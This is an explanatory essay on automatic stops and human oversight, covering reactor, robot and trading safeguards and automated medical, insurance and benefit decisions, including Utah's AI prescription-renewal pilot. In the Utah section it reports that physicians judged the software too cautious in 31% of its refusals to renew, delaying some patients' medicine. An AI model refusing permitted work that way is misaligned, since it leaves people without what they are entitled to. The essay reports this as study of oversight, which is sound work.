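The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and within three seconds a relief valve opened. After eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed at about 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had signalled the valve to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

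After two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later, the operators, facing more than 100 alarms, switched one pump off and cut back the flow from another. They had been trained not to overfill the system, and an instrument showed a high water level because steam in the reactor was pushing water towards it. But the reactor was losing water. Nobody stopped the leak until two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, when a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a backup valve. About half the core melted.

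The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This strongly supports preventing operators from cancelling a safety system that the plant still needs. It supports the 30-minute figure less strongly, because the operators misunderstood the situation for far longer. ONR warns that time may not be the main influence on how well people perform, and lists displays, procedures and training among the other influences. At Three Mile Island, a light that showed the valve's true position would probably have helped more than extra time.

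### Stopping a robot arm

Factory robots need much less diagnosis, because stopping the arm is nearly always the right response. The current standard for the robot itself is ISO 10218-1, *Robotics* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization. A second part covers the workplace around the robot, including methods of safeguarding robot cells, according to The Robot Report.

An emergency stop is usually a red button that any worker can press. It overrides every other command. Depending on the hazard, the robot either loses power at once or brakes under control and then loses power. Releasing the button does not restart the robot. The 2025 standard also includes a "normal stop" for everyday use. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the robot should make this stop safely, for instance without dropping its load, and the function should discourage workers from using the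 emergency button instead.

A worker may not see the danger or reach the button in time, so most robots also have a protective stop that works automatically. A fence surrounds the arm, and opening its gate stops the robot. Where a fence would get in the way, light beams, laser scanners or pressure-sensitive mats can detect someone entering. A gate switch doesn't detect someone who climbs over the fence. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki factory in Japan, climbed over the fence instead of opening the gate, which would have cut the power. The robot's arm pushed him into another machine and killed him.

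Engineers sometimes have to stand near a moving robot arm to program it. They carry a control with a three-position switch, and the arm moves only while they hold the switch in its middle position. The arm stops if they let go or squeeze harder, because a frightened person might do either.

In a shared workspace, a robot can adapt to the people around it through speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before she can reach it. Suppose the arm moves towards her at 1 metre a second, the sensors take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so she would cover 0.8 metres in that half second, while the arm would cover about 0.3. The sensors must therefore start to react while she is at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor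 error. If the arm moves more slowly, she can safely come closer before it has to stop.

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but keeps the contact from injuring them. ISO's 2016 specification for shared workspaces, most of which is now in the second part of the standard, set limits for different parts of the body. A robot could press on a hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but on the face with only 65 newtons.

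ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on the whole application. An arm that moves gently is still dangerous if it is holding a knife. ISO's standard for factory robots applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and does not cover military robots. Much of a factory robot's safety comes from these operating limits, because the designer knows who will be nearby and what the arm will carry.

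### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through software it had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this while counting the shares traded, and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight abandoned Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the software without testing Power Peg again. If anything now activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

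In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 am on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

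Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, and Knight had several safeguards that might have helped.

| Safeguard | Why it did not prevent the loss |
|---|---|
| Checks on new code | Knight did not require a second technician to review the installation |
| Error emails | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Reaching the limit did not stop new orders |
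| A screen for monitoring risk | It gave no alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| A cap on order prices | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction |

Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old code on those servers then began sending orders too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the technicians disabled something that was working while they were under pressure.

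The SEC had already adopted a rule in 2010 that required brokers to control these risks. Brokers must have pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it looks wrong or duplicated, or would take the firm past a set amount of capital. Knight's positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so a firm-wide limit of $150 million would have stopped the orders in about a minute without anyone having to find the fault.

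Knight's compliance reviews never considered whether the router might malfunction. Its chief executive signed the required annual certificate but certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The law already required the right protection, but no regulator had made sure that Knight had it.

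### The flash crash of May 2010

Programs can also cause harm when each works as its owner intended. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The S&P 500, an index of large companies, was about 4% below the previous day's close at 2:40 p.m. and almost 9% below it a few minutes later, according to early data from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (SEC and CFTC, 2010). By 3 p.m. it was back to about 5% below.

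*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC staff, 2010) reconstructs that day's trading. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set its program to sell at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

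At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. The pause was far too short for people to agree on what was happening, but it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another and gave buyers time to return.

Individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess it. The pauses protected each firm but together removed most of the buyers, and some shares traded for a cent. CME Group, the exchange's owner, said another problem was that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares while orders moved to other exchanges and pushed prices lower there. The CFTC and SEC did not consider this a main cause, and CME had an interest in drawing attention away from its own market.

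The large sale does not fully explain the crash either, since the firm had sold less than half its contracts when futures prices reached their lowest point. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. People still dispute how much each factor contributed, but the trading records show the programs reacting to one another.

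### Kill switches and trading halts

A pre-trade limit at one firm would have done little about the flash crash, because the problem was the interaction between many firms' programs. Exchanges, however, can pause trading for everyone. Later that month the SEC's chairman said the agency was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. The first version stopped trading in a share after its price moved 10% within five minutes, as Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* explains. Price bands later replaced it.

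Market-wide halts are older, introduced by American exchanges after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which the flash crash did not reach. Since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 has stopped trading in all shares for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Futures exchanges still use very short pauses. Interactive Brokers records several on 9 April 2025, after an announcement about American tariffs set off sharp price moves.

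A kill switch cancels a single firm's open orders and blocks new ones. American exchanges began offering them after Knight's collapse, and since 2018 European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. But someone usually has to decide to use the switch, and Knight's staff spent 45 minutes trying to repair a system they could have disconnected. A kill switch is therefore useful mainly as a backup to an automatic limit.

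### Restarting, and when stopping is dangerous

Restarting is slower than stopping and needs more human judgement. If a robot has stopped because someone opened the gate, closing the gate should not restart it, since the person may still be inside. Someone has to check that the area is empty and then reset the system from outside. Before reopening, an exchange has to check that its data is correct and that traders are ready. In August 2013 a software failure stopped trading on Nasdaq for about three hours. Nasdaq said it had fixed the fault within the first half hour and spent the rest of the time preparing to reopen in an orderly way.

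People also have to choose the limits that trigger a stop, and bad limits can cause harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in prices and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them. The regulator suspended the rule after four days.

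A more basic weakness is that an automatic stop helps only if the machine is safe once stopped. Robots usually are, although rescuers must be able to move an arm without power if it stops while pinning someone. Reactors need cooling long after they shut down. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. The tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators, cooling failed and all three cores melted. A car may need to leave a fast lane before it stops, and an air-defence system that stops during an attack leaves the people it protects exposed.

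## Medicine: reading scans, renewing prescriptions and refusing claims

Stopping a factory robot usually makes it safe, but medicine has few options that are safe by default. Missing a tumour harms the patient, but so does sending a healthy woman for a biopsy. A patient whose blood-pressure pills run out may be worse off than one whose prescription was renewed without a careful check. But doctors usually have more time to decide than drivers or traders, because a scan can wait an hour and a prescription can often wait a day. Control therefore depends less on fast reactions than on whether clinicians form their own judgement.

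### How software chose the number of readers

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because a single reader misses more cancers, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could make the second reader unnecessary for most women. Researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

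The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which explains nearly all of the 44% cut in reading work that the trial measured.

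A radiologist read every image, so the software could not clear a woman by itself. But the software decided whether one radiologist or two would read the image, and nobody approved that decision. If it gave a low score to an image that showed a cancer, only one radiologist read the image, and that radiologist saw the reassuring score.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
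| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first results were less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and those without it found 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When all the women were included, the detection rate was 29% higher with AI support.

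Screening can find more cancers without improving, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Jessie Gommers and colleagues therefore counted "interval cancers", which are diagnosed between screenings and include tumours that the radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was only about 11 women, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

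Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them early may save lives, but nobody yet knows whether it will. The trial used one program in one region of Sweden, so other hospitals can't assume the same results.

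### When the software is wrong

MASAI measured how well radiologists and software performed together. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested what radiologists do when the software is wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

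| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain because only five radiologists were very experienced and the two columns cover different mammograms, so some of the gap could come from harder images. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

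In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a working program that made its own mistakes. Forty clinicians looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans, once with the program and once without it. The program raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But the researchers attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors to automation bias, and clinicians at every level of experience made such errors.

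### Why a trial can show benefit while experiments show bias

The knee study shows how both findings can be true, because software can cause some errors while preventing many more. At the study's error rates, clinicians making 1,000 diagnoses would get 128 wrong by themselves and 36 wrong with the software. Automation bias would cause about 16 of those 36 errors.

A trial like MASAI measures overall results, so it can show a benefit even if radiologists nearly always follow the software's mistakes, as long as those mistakes are rare. Dratsch and colleagues studied how radiologists respond when the software is wrong. Their software was wrong in 30% of the later cases, an error rate that would make a real product useless but that let them observe many mistakes in a short experiment.

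MASAI therefore shows that its radiologists worked well with software of that quality, but not that they resisted automation bias. If a new scanner or software update made the scores less accurate, the radiologists might not notice, and the benefit could shrink or disappear. Hospitals that use such software need to keep comparing its scores with later diagnoses, which is the systemic oversight Gaube and colleagues recommend.

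The order in which people see information also matters. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the image went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI could raise a concern but could not lead a radiologist to dismiss her own at the first reading. But two people must still read every image, so the hospital saves much less work. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the software's answer in the cases where it is most likely to mislead, and estimate that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%.

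The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to stay alert to automation bias. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites the knee study as evidence that this alertness can fail. He adds that regulators can check whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but have trouble checking whether she can correct the machine.

### Losing the skill

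Bainbridge warned that operators lose their skills when a machine does the work, and a study of colonoscopy gives some evidence of this in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without such software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

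Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop that large within months would be worrying. But the study only compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. Even with the software switched on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, less than before the software arrived, which suggests that something besides lost skill may have changed. The study is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a good reason to run a longer trial. Until someone runs one, hospitals could have doctors do some procedures without the software, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

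### Utah's renewal pilot

Radiologists have to look at an image even if software influences them, but Utah is testing whether some prescriptions need a doctor's attention at all. Around the start of 2026, the state began a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a private company, renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

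The list covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The software can't start a new treatment or change a dose. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity, confirms that she is in Utah and chooses a drug.
2. The software checks pharmacy records to confirm that she already has a prescription for it.
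3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health.
4. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician if something is unclear. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.
5. A physician reviews the recommendation before it reaches the pharmacy.

In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the programme as working "without physician involvement", but because of the fifth step, this has not happened yet. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

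That step applies only in the first of three phases. In the second, a physician would review each renewal soon after the software issues it, and in the third, physicians would check random samples, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). But Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that only 10% of cases would be checked in the second phase (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Either way, a patient could take an unsuitable drug before any doctor had looked at her case.

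### What the first five months show

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They asked for more information in the rest, and a second physician reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. The software declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of these. So out of 100 requests, the first physician would have accepted about 66 renewals and questioned six or seven, and about nine patients would have had to wait for a physician unnecessarily.

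After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analysis used a published scale and rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

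These results are encouraging but not strong enough to justify removing the physician. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own. The standard behind the 97% figure was lenient, because a renewal needed the approval of only one of two physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. But the physicians judged each renewal from the information the software had collected, so they could easily miss a problem that it never asked about. They also saw its recommendation, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did. A better test would have other physicians interview some of the patients and decide without seeing the software's answer. The state has started an independent review.

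### The doctors' objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said nobody had consulted them beforehand, and some had called the pilot practising medicine without a licence. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the chair, Alan Smith, feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". The state refused, mainly because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a fair defence of the first phase, but not of the later ones, which remove this safeguard.

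The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argued in June that agreement between software and physicians does not prove that the software is safe to use alone. The College wants independent evidence on whether the software misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse. It also points out that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting sicker.

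The software's limited information about the patient makes this harder. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not her recent blood test results or whether a hospital doctor has stopped one of the drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. But the office also compares the software with current practice, in which clinicians often approve renewals from a queue after a brief look and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. About 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, so a stricter rule could leave some of them without their medicine.

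The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or speak to a clinician, but not require either. This seems reasonable while a physician checks every renewal. It would be harder to defend once physicians stop doing so, when perhaps nobody would notice what a missing record would have shown. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring extra questions and physician visits for blood thinners such as apixaban.

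### Who pays if a renewal goes wrong

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows patients to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against the two state agencies that signed it. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its software. Yet its terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice waiver and exempt prescription renewals from the damages limit. It argued that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement and should bear the same responsibility as others who do.

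Courts have not yet decided how malpractice law applies to this kind of software. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this is mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the drugs low-risk, but warns that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use.

Utah has already gone further, and since 5 October has let an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' within about a week, and then at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Acne creams are a sensible place to start, since their usual side effects are redness and peeling. But each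 prescription carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it. If the state expects that person to answer for a prescription she has never seen, she could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the app's mistakes.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Utah's doctors want to keep a physician in the loop, but a physician in the loop may not consider each case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica described how the American insurer Cigna used a program to check some claims against a list of the tests and treatments it would pay for with each diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to Cigna's doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about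 100 hours in total.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the program was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it covered common, low-cost procedures, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. That is true, but a patient whose claim is refused may have to pay the bill. Whether the program counts as AI matters little here. If the figures are right, the doctors had the authority to disagree but not the time or information, so their approval was token review.

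Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing that their plans had promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns patients who were still receiving care. After a hospital stay, an older person may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, estimated how long using a program called nH Predict, which compared the patient with records of similar people. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients’ rehab care* (2023) that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay.

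Such a target would make the prediction hard for employees to overrule, even if they were formally free to do so. A woman who falls in her second week may need more days than the average patient like her, but an employee who granted them would miss the target. UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict to guide care planning, not to decide coverage, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

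The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They claim that the program is wrong 90% of the time, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. That figure can't establish the error rate for all refusals, because very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. A reversal rate that high still suggests that many of the refusals were careless. In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue the other two, which are that UnitedHealth broke its contract and failed to act in good faith, because its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

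A Senate subcommittee's *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews at the time, but the figures do not show how much this contributed to the rise. In 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use a program to predict the length of a patient's stay, but cannot end care based on that prediction alone.

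### California's rule on refusals

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an insurer may let software approve a treatment, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may refuse, delay or change one on grounds of medical necessity. Software that helps with these decisions must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. State regulators can inspect the software.

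The difference makes sense because the two mistakes harm different people. Insurers have good reason to look for wrong approvals, which cost them money. But a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without treatment, and she may not have the energy to appeal. Automatic approvals also give clinicians more time for the cases they might refuse.

Cigna's doctors had licences too, so requiring a licensed person would not by itself prevent what ProPublica described. The law also requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But it sets no minimum time, and a signature doesn't show how long the review took. Regulators could check by asking insurers how many claims each clinician refuses in an hour and how many of those refusals are reversed on appeal.

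The law also leaves out many patients. It covers health plans that California regulates, but generally not plans that large employers fund themselves, which come under federal law. It does not cover the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case either.

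## Automated benefit decisions: Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

Cigna's doctors signed each refusal, though they spent only about a second on it. Two governments went further and let software decide that people owed money for benefits they had already received. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to find unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Both governments largely relied on the accused person to notice a mistake and prove it.

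### How averaging creates a debt

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, works out unemployment and student benefits fortnight by fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight gets the full payment, and the payment shrinks as earnings rise. The tax office usually had only a yearly total from each employer. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one.

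Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the second half, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
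| What she received in benefits | $0 | $500 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| What averaging says she should have received | Not claiming | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850, most of the $6,500 she received, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who claims all year and earns the same every fortnight. It also works if their earnings stay between $100 and $1,100 a fortnight, because each dollar in that range reduces the benefit equally. It fails for people who move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be affected, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

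### The checks that Robodebt removed

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years. Before Robodebt, an officer who saw a discrepancy looked at the person's file and asked her about it. If that did not settle the matter, the officer could require the employer to provide payroll records. Officers sometimes used averaging, but mainly when they could not get better evidence. The work was slow, and the department completed only about 20,000 cases a year.

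In July 2016 the department introduced an online system that directed people to a website to assess their own debts, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017). Staff no longer routinely examined the file or contacted the employer first. Recipients had to find their payslips or bank statements and enter their earnings for each fortnight, sometimes as far back as 2010–11. If they did not reply, or accepted the annual figure, the software averaged it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) observes that the system used the same calculation as before but with different information.

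This shifted the burden of proof. Under Australian law the government needs evidence that someone owes a debt, but in practice the recipient now had to show that she did not. She might have moved house and never seen the letter, or her old employer might have closed.

By early 2017 the department was sending about 20,000 notices a week, with a reported error rate of 20%, according to *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017). The true rate was probably higher, because people who could not find their payslips or never replied could not show that their notices were wrong.

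### What officials had been told

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to an overview from APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* records that Holmes also found it remarkable how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal.

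In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised officials that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view, and it continued to average other recipients' income.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the system's planning and testing in April 2017. But he also called it "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports. That was true only when recipients entered their full fortnightly earnings, which some could not do. His finding still made the scheme easier to defend.

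The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Albanese said in his statement that there were more than 500,000 victims.

In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on averaging and settled a class action. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding about A$750 million it had collected. After the Royal Commission exposed how much officials had known, the claimants sought more, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. An official inquiry had found in 2024 that the official who headed the department from 2017 breached public service rules 13 times,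 partly by misrepresenting legal advice.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's system made a more serious accusation. Robodebt claimed that people had received too much, but MiDAS also decided that they had lied. Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional false statement or omission, and the software had no means of assessing intent. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how it reached a finding anyway:

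1. MiDAS compared unemployment claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not listed wages by week, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. A man who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits would appear to have been working while he claimed.
2. The software sent him a questionnaire. It asked whether he had intentionally given false information and why he had believed he was entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers.
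3. If he did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS found that he had committed fraud. It also found fraud if he ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for him, even if he denied lying.
4. It demanded repayment with interest and a penalty, which was four times the overpayment if that came to $500 or more.
5. If he did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment again, and the state could then take his tax refunds and part of his wages.

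Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS could review claims from the previous six years, so it sent letters to people who had stopped claiming benefits long before and had often moved. Those who had chosen to go paperless received an email that told them to check their account but did not mention fraud. When letters came back undelivered, the system kept sending mail to the same address.

One notice listed Khadija Cole's earnings as exactly $733.45 for every week from April to June 2014. Wages are unlikely to be that uniform, but dividing a quarter's earnings by its 13 weeks gives the same figure for each week. The agency sought repayment of $4,706 in benefits from her, plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case is evidence of how the formula worked, not of her innocence.

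CSG, the contractor managing Michigan's project, had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they considered too harsh on claimants. Their reluctance may have been a bad habit or a sign that the evidence was often weak. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency made over 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, more than five times its yearly average.

### Findings with and without an investigator

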